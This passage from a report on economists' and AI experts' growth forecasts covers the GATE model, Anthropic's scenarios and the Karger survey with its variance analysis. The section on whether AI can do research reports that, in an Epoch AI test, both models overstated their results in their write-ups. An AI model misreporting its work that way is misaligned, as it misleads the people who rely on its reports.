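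GATE includes bottlenecks. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Epoch AI also tested three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think AI might never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs never find others. With all three, the model still predicts 12 percent growth once AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth around the point of full automation.

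GATE's forecast for investment has already failed. The model's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner in the model is willing to spend enormous sums to automate their work sooner. Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing too little, but also that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even with two of the brakes, the planner invests 15 percent of world output in the first year, far more than anyone has invested. Since growth in GATE depends on that investment, its dates for fast growth are not credible. Epoch AI itself called the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

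Ege Erdil has said that he does not predict 30 percent growth for the United States within ten years, but he doubts that such growth will come soon much more than he doubts that it will come at all. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two, but did not expect this before 2045. They co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

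In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of both widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Their odds of explosive growth must therefore be higher if AI does replace most labour. By their account, Davidson gave explosive growth only a 30 percent chance, even assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They caution against putting much confidence in their own estimate, because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They also take regulation seriously as an obstacle, though they think governments around the world would have to cooperate for a long time to prevent explosive growth.

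### One model, three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows how much a forecast can vary when only the inputs change. Korinek and colleagues use a model in which AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Without AI, the model economy grows by 2 percent a year, with 3.8 percent unemployment.

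| Assumptions and results for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
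| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Result:** GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| **Result:** unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| **Result:** labour's share of income (60 percent without AI) | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and the extreme one adds more than 13. Their assumptions about AI's reach, use and usefulness each differ by at most a factor of three (measuring the productivity gain in logarithms, as the model does). But the model multiplies the three together, so the combined effect and the gain in GDP are both 20 times as large in the extreme scenario.

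The extreme scenario requires very rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 imply that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of the economy's work. That share would have to reach 30 percent in three and a half years.

It also requires a lot of new capital. By 2030, the country has 56 percent more machinery, buildings and computers than it would have had without AI, and this contributes more to GDP than the rise in TFP does. The model puts GDP 32 percent above its path without AI. That figure falls to 21 percent if investors respond less readily to higher returns than the model assumes, and rises to 43 percent if they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the usual return. GDP therefore depends heavily on how fast companies can finance and build data centres, even with AI's abilities held fixed.

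In this model, growth reaches 15 percent because firms hand over a large share of cognitive work to AI within a few years, not because growth is self-reinforcing. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe such a surge and note that it could be temporary. Once AI did all the cognitive work it could, growth would fall back unless robots began to take over physical work, a possibility that Korinek and colleagues leave out.

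The model includes automated research only in a weak form. AI makes the economy richer, and research receives a slightly rising share of GDP with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, the research budget in 2030 is therefore about a third larger than it would be without AI. With a return to research of 0.35, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the increase takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher.

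This result depends heavily on the assumption about research effort. If AI had suddenly multiplied research effort by ten in mid-2026, the same formula would put the stock of ideas about 35 percent above its usual path by 2030. Korinek and colleagues chose not to model AI that improves itself, and instead included any such gains in their assumptions about how useful AI becomes. Research therefore has a small effect in their scenarios mostly because of how they set up the model.

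The scenarios come from people with ties to the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attributes the model to the company's Economics team. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Korinek as an economist at Anthropic, and Korinek's slides for a June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, *Transformative AI* (2026), list both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute. Jones joined the company that month. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Anthropic gains if investors and customers believe that AI will transform the economy, and the model's starting value for AI's reach comes from records of how people use Claude. But Korinek and colleagues publish their equations and let anyone change the inputs in an online tool, so sceptics can check how each assumption affects the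 results.

### Whether AI can do research yet

Automated research can speed up growth only if AI can do research largely without people. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

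*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes an earlier test in which AI agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

AI does better when researchers can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. People had already identified these problems and found a way to score them. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

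Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI models. *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. More capable models were no better at this, at least on a small set of proposals from one field.

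Research also has weak links if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Suppose AI becomes 100 times as productive at running experiments, people still do the other half of the work, and the elasticity of substitution between the halves is 0.5. Research effort then only doubles, and at a return of one third, technology eventually becomes 26 percent more advanced than it would have been. If AI became 100 times as productive at both halves, research effort would rise a hundredfold and technology would eventually become 4.6 times as advanced.

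## What do both groups say when asked the same questions?

The forecasters discussed so far chose their own definitions, dates and assumptions, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues asked both groups the same questions. Their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 work in the industry and 25 on AI policy at US think tanks and similar organisations. Superforecasters have a measured record of very accurate predictions, and most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

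The survey took about eight hours. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and could win another $500 for writing the best explanations. The prizes rewarded good reasoning because nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet.

Respondents first gave an overall forecast for each economic outcome, based on everything they believed about AI and the economy. They then gave conditional forecasts, assuming in each that a particular scenario for AI had come true. An economist who doubted that AI would improve much therefore had to say what would happen if it did.

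### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | does about half of the freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | does almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | runs laboratories, with human assistants, that rapidly improve solar cells | cuts years of research to months or days |
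| Business | resolves most customer complaints | can replace nearly all customer-service staff | runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots at home | load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | load one in any US home as fast as most people | wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The scenarios don't specify how much firms and households use these abilities, because laws, habits or slow reorganisation could limit their use.

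Respondents imagined a panel of experts meeting at the end of 2030 to choose the scenario that best matched the world. They gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The average economist gave slow progress 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters expected a little less progress, giving slow 45 percent and rapid 13 percent.

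AI already seems to be better at software than the slow scenario describes, since METR's longest time horizon is now 27 hours, although METR's tasks are better defined than most freelance jobs. The 39 percent chance that economists gave slow progress therefore looks high, unless robots improve so slowly that the panel chooses that scenario anyway.

### What the groups forecast

The table gives each group's median answers. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

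| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10 percent | 15 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| Yearly growth 2025–29, overall forecast | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Yearly growth 2025–29, rapid scenario | 3.3 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Yearly growth 2045–49, overall forecast | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.8 percent |
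| Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | 3.5 percent | 5.3 percent | 4.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Middle half of the answers in the row above | 3.0 to 4.5 | 3.1 to 10.0 | 2.6 to 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.0 |
| Labour force participation 2050, overall forecast | 58.3 percent | 60 percent | 58.2 percent | 60 percent |
| Labour force participation 2050, rapid scenario | 55 percent | 54 percent | 54.6 percent | 57.7 percent |

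Economists and AI experts forecast nearly the same growth for the rest of this decade. For the late 2040s, their median forecasts differ by 1.8 percentage points even in the rapid scenario. Published forecasts from the two camps often differ by more than 10 points.

The AI experts disagree with one another more than they disagree with the economists. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expect growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter expect 3.1 percent or less. Individual respondents are also unsure. On the same question, the median economist sees a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

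The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is less cautious than it looks, because it already includes about half a point for better AI. They expect only 2 percent growth if AI progress is slow. Karger and colleagues compared the overall forecast with nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029 from government agencies, banks and other institutions. Eight of these are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the White House budget office's is 2.8 percent. Going from slow to rapid AI progress adds 1.3 points to the economists' growth forecast for the late 2020s and 1.5 points for the late 2040s, which is about the upper limit of economists' published estimates.

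Convincing economists that AI will progress rapidly would therefore raise their growth forecasts only modestly. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast for this decade would rise from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. This fits the paper's statistical analysis, which found that most of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects and little is about the speed of AI progress.

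A percentage point of growth still matters over decades. The economists' forecasts imply an economy of $54.7 trillion by 2050 in the rapid scenario, 25 percent larger than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001.

The forecasts for work are more dramatic. In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050. The rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mostly to an ageing population. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Without that adjustment, the median forecast would be 58 percent rather than 55.

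Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of US wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023, but they expect the median household's income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody explained how this could happen while workers' share of output falls. The two are compatible because the economists forecast that output will grow to about 2.3 times its present level while labour's share falls from 55 to 45 percent, so workers' total pay would still nearly double.

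### Why economists expect so little from rapid AI

In their written explanations, economists most often argued that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. Some expected an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration to offset part of AI's contribution, and others expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit it. A few thought that very rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

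Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when AI that can outperform people at most tasks would have been available for at least 15 years. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, its effect should be largest around then. Yet the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario rises by only 0.2 points between the two periods.

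In late 2024, generative AI assisted with roughly 3 percent of US work hours. In the rapid scenario, economists expect that share to reach 24 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, while AI experts expect 60 percent in 2050. The two groups predict almost the same use in 2050 but different growth, so they must disagree about how much each hour of use adds to output. Weak links in the remaining 38 percent of hours could explain the economists' lower growth forecast.

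Economists were similarly cautious about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure. They expected it to add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030.

The questions could also have missed forecasts of a boom in the 2030s, because they covered only 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. One economist wrote that growth would be highest while firms were adopting AI and would fall afterward. The $54.7 trillion figure leaves out such a boom because it is based on the assumption that growth changes steadily between the two periods.

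### Why the groups look so alike

Marginal Revolution's post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicted that the survey's estimates would be the best available for some time. They are easier to compare than forecasts from separate papers, but several features of the survey could have made the two groups look more alike than they are.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3 percent) completed the survey, and the researchers removed 26 of those who did not meet their criteria. Their list of people at AI companies had about 2,200 entries, counting some people twice. Only 30 people from that list finished the survey, and 27 remained in the final sample, too few to represent an industry. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent people, but only two economists from that group are among the 69.

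It is unclear which way this biases the results. Employees who see AI changing their own work fastest may be too busy for an eight-hour survey, and $100 an hour is unlikely to tempt a senior AI researcher. But people who expect AI to transform the economy have more reason to spend a day answering questions about it. Published forecasts also have a selection problem, because a prediction of 30 percent growth attracts much more attention than one of 2.5 percent.

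Medians also hide extreme views. About a dozen AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the rapid scenario. If each of them had written 100 percent instead, the group's median would still be 5.3 percent.

The paper's charts of each group's combined forecasts hide extreme views in another way. To stop a few large numbers from dominating, the researchers counted any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent. This cap does not change the medians in the table, but it reduces the measured disagreement because a forecast of 30 percent growth counts the same as a forecast of 10 percent. The AI experts' combined forecast reaches the cap at the 90th percentile, so it gives at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more.

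Respondents may also have relied too heavily on the past. The forecast entry page prominently displayed a chart of historical growth, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept the answers close to the trend. Respondents also saw how an earlier panel of experts had answered a similar question about the three scenarios.

Finally, people may have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics, which may not advance together. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed AI would be better at cognitive work and worse at physical work than described. That difference matters a lot for growth if physical tasks are the weak links. The descriptions also stop at 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves how AI would improve over the following 20 years.

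### A participant who expected far more

One superforecaster explained their answers in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). They gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and slow progress 3 percent. They expected the US economy to grow by 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make it about 260 times larger. Their low forecast, 11 percent a year, is more than twice the median economist's high forecast of 5 percent.

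The blogger had kept no record of the original answers, so they took these from a nearly identical survey in February 2026. The blogger thought many of the other participants' forecasts would prove about ten times too low.

The blogger thinks the distinction between what AI can do and how fast it spreads makes sense for a few years but not for decades. Existing firms may reorganise slowly, but capable AI could start new companies that employ few people and drive the old ones out of business. Human-level AI would also act like very rapid population growth, much as in the explosive-growth models that Trammell and Korinek review.

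The blogger's forecasts changed little between moderate and rapid progress by 2030, because the blogger expected machines to replace most human labour in the 2030s either way. The blogger suspected that other participants had assumed AI would improve quickly until 2030 and then stop, which would let them avoid unusual predictions for 2050. An economist quoted in the post came closer to the blogger's view. The economist described the best case for 2050 as "material utopia for all" and entered 20 percent growth for it, but warned that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

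The idea of new AI-run companies seriously challenges forecasts that rely on slow reorganisation. It is less convincing for hospitals, power plants and building sites, where a new company needs the same permits and equipment as an old one. The blogger's explanation of the consensus is a guess about what other people were thinking. In their written reasons, the economists mention delays and shortages much more than a halt in AI progress.

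### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The nearly identical survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind much of the Karger survey, started LEAP in June 2025 and will run it for three years. The panel sends monthly questions about AI to more than 300 experts, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts' answers also differed little between professions. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, only 32 were statistically significant, close to the number expected by chance.

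The institute first reported, incorrectly, that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it should answer 23 percent, even if they thought it had almost no chance of being the most common choice. Readers pointed out the mistake in late 2025, and the institute changed the wording of its report. The Karger survey avoids the problem by asking how likely each scenario is to be the most common choice.

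In February 2026 LEAP asked its members a shorter version of the Karger survey. The table compares the median answers.

| | Chance of rapid scenario: Karger survey | LEAP | Growth around 2050 in rapid scenario: Karger survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10 percent | 20 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| AI experts | 15 percent | 23 percent | 5.3 percent | 6.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 10 percent | 15 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.4 percent |
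| Public | 19 percent | 20 percent | 4.5 percent | 5.0 percent |

LEAP's economists thought rapid AI progress was twice as likely as the Karger survey's economists did, yet both groups expected 2.5 percent growth for the rest of this decade. Some of the difference in their views of AI may be due to news that arrived during the Karger survey, and some may be due to who was chosen for each survey.

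LEAP also provides some evidence on the two main doubts about the Karger survey. It surveyed 126 AI experts, more than twice as many as Karger and colleagues did, and their forecasts were similar, so the modest medians are probably not an accident of one small sample. Both surveys could still have missed insiders who were too busy or uninterested to take part. According to Bayesian Investor, LEAP asked about average growth from 2030 to 2050. If so, the forecasts would include any boom in the 2030s, and the median economist still expected only 4 percent a year.

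### The Clark Center's polls

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of leading economists, the group that Karger and colleagues had the most trouble recruiting. In 2025 it asked whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* gives the results, weighted by each economist's confidence.

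| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US panel | 4 percent | 42 percent | 47 percent | 8 percent |
| European panel | 2 percent | 42 percent | 50 percent | 6 percent |

Acemoglu was among the few who disagreed, writing that AI applications that could substantially raise productivity "aren't around yet". Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought official statistics would understate them at first.

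The poll did not define "substantial", so respondents could agree with the statement without expecting fast growth. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed because he thought AI would more likely than not add at least 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An AI insider who expects 20 percent growth would have chosen the same answer.

The leading economists on the Clark Center's US panel were no more certain about jobs. *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) describes them as "rather unsure" whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Economists in the Karger survey were more definite, expecting unemployment of 6 percent in 2050 even in the rapid scenario, while AI experts expected 8 percent.

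## Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

An economist who expects growth of 2.5 percent and an AI researcher who expects 20 percent may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or they may agree on that and disagree about what firms and households will do with it. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which disagreement explains most of the gap.

Cunningham thinks people disagree mostly because they expect different kinds of AI. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. He thought three economic questions mattered less: how much AI affects the economy today, how quickly its use will spread, and how easily AI's services can replace people's. Karger and colleagues tested his claim with their survey and concluded that economists mostly disagree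 about what capable AI would do to the economy.

### The case that people expect different AI

Published forecasts offer some good evidence for Cunningham's view. The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel effectively assume that AI stops improving, while the highest forecasts assume it will be able to do all work. Forecasters who make such different assumptions about AI may still share a theory of the economy. For this reason, Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu's scepticism is partly compatible with Trammell and Korinek's optimism.

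But outdated assumptions about AI only partly explain why the lowest forecasts are so low. Even with the share of tasks and the savings from Anthropic's extreme scenario, Acemoglu's formula gives only 0.34 points a year, far below what most AI insiders expect. Cunningham could reply that those inputs still describe AI that is much less capable than a person.

Economists' assumptions in their papers can also differ from their beliefs. In the Karger survey, the average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a 61 percent chance, so few expect AI to stand still. If low forecasts came mainly from assuming no progress, these economists should have predicted much faster growth than the published papers do, but their median forecast was only 2.5 percent.

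### Forecasts that assume the same AI

If people mainly disagree about AI, their forecasts should move closer together once they all assume the same AI. The table shows the yearly growth that economists in the Karger survey predicted for 2025 to 2029.

| Assumption about AI | Median | Middle half of the answers | Width of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall forecast) | 2.5 percent | 2.0 to 3.0 percent | 1.0 points |
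| Slow progress | 2.0 percent | 1.5 to 2.2 percent | 0.7 points |
| Moderate progress | 2.6 percent | 2.2 to 3.0 percent | 0.8 points |
| Rapid progress | 3.3 percent | 2.9 to 4.5 percent | 1.6 points |

The economists' forecasts are a little closer together than their overall forecasts when everyone assumes slow or moderate AI progress, and further apart when everyone assumes rapid progress. The pattern is stronger among the AI experts. The middle half of their answers spans 1.1 points in the overall forecast and 3 points in the rapid scenario.

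This counts against Cunningham's view, because agreement on the economics should show up in the rapid scenario. But we can't tell from the comparison how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the overall forecasts.

### Dividing up the variance

To measure those contributions, Karger and colleagues use variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then an AI scenario according to that person's probabilities, then a growth rate from the range that person considers possible in that scenario. After many repetitions, the growth rates will be spread out for four reasons:

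- Each forecaster is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.
- Forecasters disagree about how fast it would grow in a given scenario. (Call this disagreement about effects.)
- Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will come.
- Forecasters disagree about how likely the scenarios are. (Call this disagreement about progress.)

The method divides the total variance among these four sources. Respondents gave a full range of possible outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. The researchers therefore combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario and work out its range from the two that respondents gave.

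Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40 percent | 8.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Forecaster B | 10 percent | 6.0 percent | 2.4 percent |

Economists and AI researchers agree that rapid AI progress would transform growth, and disagree mainly about whether it is coming. Both are slightly unsure of their growth figures, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 0.9 points for rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

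The contribution of disagreement about progress is:

(average growth with rapid progress − average growth without it)² × variance of the probabilities

Average growth is 7.6 percent with rapid progress and 2.24 percent without it, a difference of 5.36 percentage points. The 7.6 percent is closer to A's figure than to B's because A gives rapid progress four times the probability that B does, and so counts four times as much in the average. The average probability of rapid progress is 25 percent, and each forecaster is 15 percentage points from it, so the variance of the probabilities is 0.15², or 0.0225. Multiplying 5.36² by 0.0225 gives 0.65, about 11 percent of the total variance of 6.05.

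Disagreement about effects contributes only 3 percent in this example. Cunningham's diagnosis would therefore be correct for A and B, so the method doesn't rule it out in advance. The economists' real forecasts give a very different result.

| Source of variance | Two imaginary forecasters | Economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8 percent | 78.7 percent |
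| Disagreement about effects | 3.1 percent | 16.1 percent |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will come | 78 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement about progress | 11 percent | 0.3 percent |

More than four-fifths of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast, rather than from disagreement between them. Ruling out rapid progress would reduce the standard deviation of the combined growth forecast by only 9 percent, from 1.49 to 1.36 points. Knowing that progress will be rapid would raise it by a third, to 1.98 points. One respondent explained that rapid progress could bring faster innovation, but could also come with expensive retooling and AI that fails in complicated jobs.

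The rest of the variance comes from disagreement among the economists, and their different views of AI's effects account for about fifty times as much of it as their different views of AI's progress. Views of effects also account for far more of the variance in forecasts of growth in the late 2040s (19.4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for views of progress) and of labour force participation in 2050 (39.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent).

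### Why disagreement about progress counts for so little

The economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. The variance figures imply that, on average, they think it would add about one percentage point to growth.

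Suppose an economist expects rapid AI to add one percentage point to growth. Raising the probability of rapid AI from 6.7 to 20 percent then raises the economist's growth forecast by 0.133 × 1, or about 0.1 points. If the economist instead expects growth of 15 percent with rapid AI and 2.5 percent without it, the same change in probability raises the forecast by 0.133 × 12.5, or about 1.7 points.

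The share of variance that comes from disagreement about progress therefore depends heavily on what people believe about AI's effects, because the formula squares the difference in growth. If every economist expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of around 15 percent, and their probabilities and other disagreements stayed the same, disagreement about progress would contribute about three times as much variance as disagreement about effects. The two would contribute equally if economists expected rapid AI progress to add around seven percentage points to growth.

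The survey caps growth rates at 10 percent, so the method can record a difference of at most seven or eight points. Among people who expect explosive growth, this would hide much of the effect of disagreeing about AI progress. The cap makes little difference to the economists' results for this decade, because few of them expect such growth.

The 0.3 percent figure therefore describes economists who expect modest effects, and it would not hold for people who expect enormous ones. If two AI insiders agreed that human-level AI would bring 30 percent growth but disagreed about whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2045, their forecasts for the 2030s would be very different, for the reason Cunningham gives.

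### Disagreements about AI that look like disagreements about the economy

The researchers combine slow and moderate AI progress into one category, so disagreement about which of the two is likelier gets counted as disagreement about AI's economic effects. A quarter of economists give slow progress a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter give it 60 percent or more. But economists expect only 0.6 points more growth from moderate progress than from slow progress, so the error probably accounts for 1 or 2 percent of the variance. Correcting it would raise the share due to disagreement about progress to several times the published 0.3 percent, still much less than the 16.1 percent due to disagreement about effects.

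Karger and colleagues concede that their case against Cunningham is weaker if people who assumed the same scenario imagined different AI, for example AI that barely matches the description or AI that goes far beyond it. They think the effect is limited, because respondents' written explanations suggest that most people read the scenarios in much the same way.

The problem is more serious for the forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two people might both expect slow progress until then, but one might expect human-level AI by 2040 while the other expects AI to remain weak until 2050. They disagree about AI, but the method counts this as a disagreement about the economy. This could especially affect the AI experts' results. Disagreement about effects makes up 31 percent of the variance in their growth forecasts for the late 2040s, and nearly four-fifths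 of that disagreement arises in the combined slow and moderate scenario. An extreme case is the superforecaster who predicted growth of 32 percent a year and whose forecasts hardly changed between moderate and rapid progress.

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are better evidence because AI has little time to depart from the scenario. Even in these forecasts, some of the disagreement about effects may have nothing to do with AI. Of the 16.1 percent, 10.5 points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. When economists assume slow AI progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still runs from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. They may disagree about immigration, ageing or trade. Economists disagree more about growth in the rapid scenario, but its contribution to the total is small because they give it an average probability of only 14 percent.

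Karger and colleagues also excluded people whose answers contradicted each other, which removed about a fifth of the AI experts' growth forecasts for this decade. For example, someone might give rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expect it to bring 10 percent growth, but also say that growth is very unlikely to exceed 5 percent. People who think rapid progress is likely and would have large effects can more easily contradict themselves in this way, so excluding them may understate the importance of disagreement about AI progress.

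None of these problems is likely to reverse the result for economists. Even when they all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts for this decade goes no higher than 4.5 percent.

### Disagreement between the two camps

The headline result is about disagreement among economists, but Cunningham wanted to explain why forecasts differ so much between camps. The same calculation gives similar results for the other groups. The table shows how much of the variance in growth forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement.

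| Group | 2025–29: effects | 2025–29: progress | 2045–49: effects | 2045–49: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1 percent | 0.3 percent | 19.4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| AI experts | 14.3 percent | 0.5 percent | 31.1 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Economists and AI experts combined | 15.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 26.3 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 10.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 18.2 percent | 0.3 percent |
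| Public | 17.5 percent | 0.8 percent | 29.2 percent | 0.3 percent |

The combined row is the most relevant to the dispute between economists and AI experts, and it hardly differs from the other rows. But it also includes the disagreements within each group, which are larger.

A rough way to isolate the difference between the groups is to swap their answers. These are the medians for the late 2040s:

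| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' probability | 38 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| AI experts' probability | 30 percent | 50 percent | 15 percent |
| Economists' growth forecast | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts' growth forecast | 2.6 percent | 4.0 percent | 5.3 percent |

Weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their own probabilities for AI progress by 2030 (scaled to add up to 100 percent) gives an average of about 2.6 percent. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead raises it to 2.7 percent. Keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI experts' growth forecasts raises it to 3.6 percent. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly, but the AI experts' views on growth change the average about ten times as much as their views on AI progress by 2030.

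The AI experts predict faster growth than the economists even if AI progress is slow. They may think that modest AI does more for the economy than the economists expect, or that AI will catch up after 2030, which Cunningham would count as a disagreement about AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study by Karger and colleagues also can't explain the views of people who predict growth of 20 or 30 percent, because hardly any of them took part. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may have missed the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. Their result therefore applies to typical members of each group, and Cunningham could still be right about those at the extremes.

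### Anthropic's survey of the public and its own staff

Anthropic has since surveyed many more insiders, all its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' answers with those of the American public to find out whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how quickly its abilities will spread through the economy. Jones and Korinek are co-authors.

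*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR, describes the method in detail. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 staff from every department. Both groups answered mostly the same questions about what AI can do, how much people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs.

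| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
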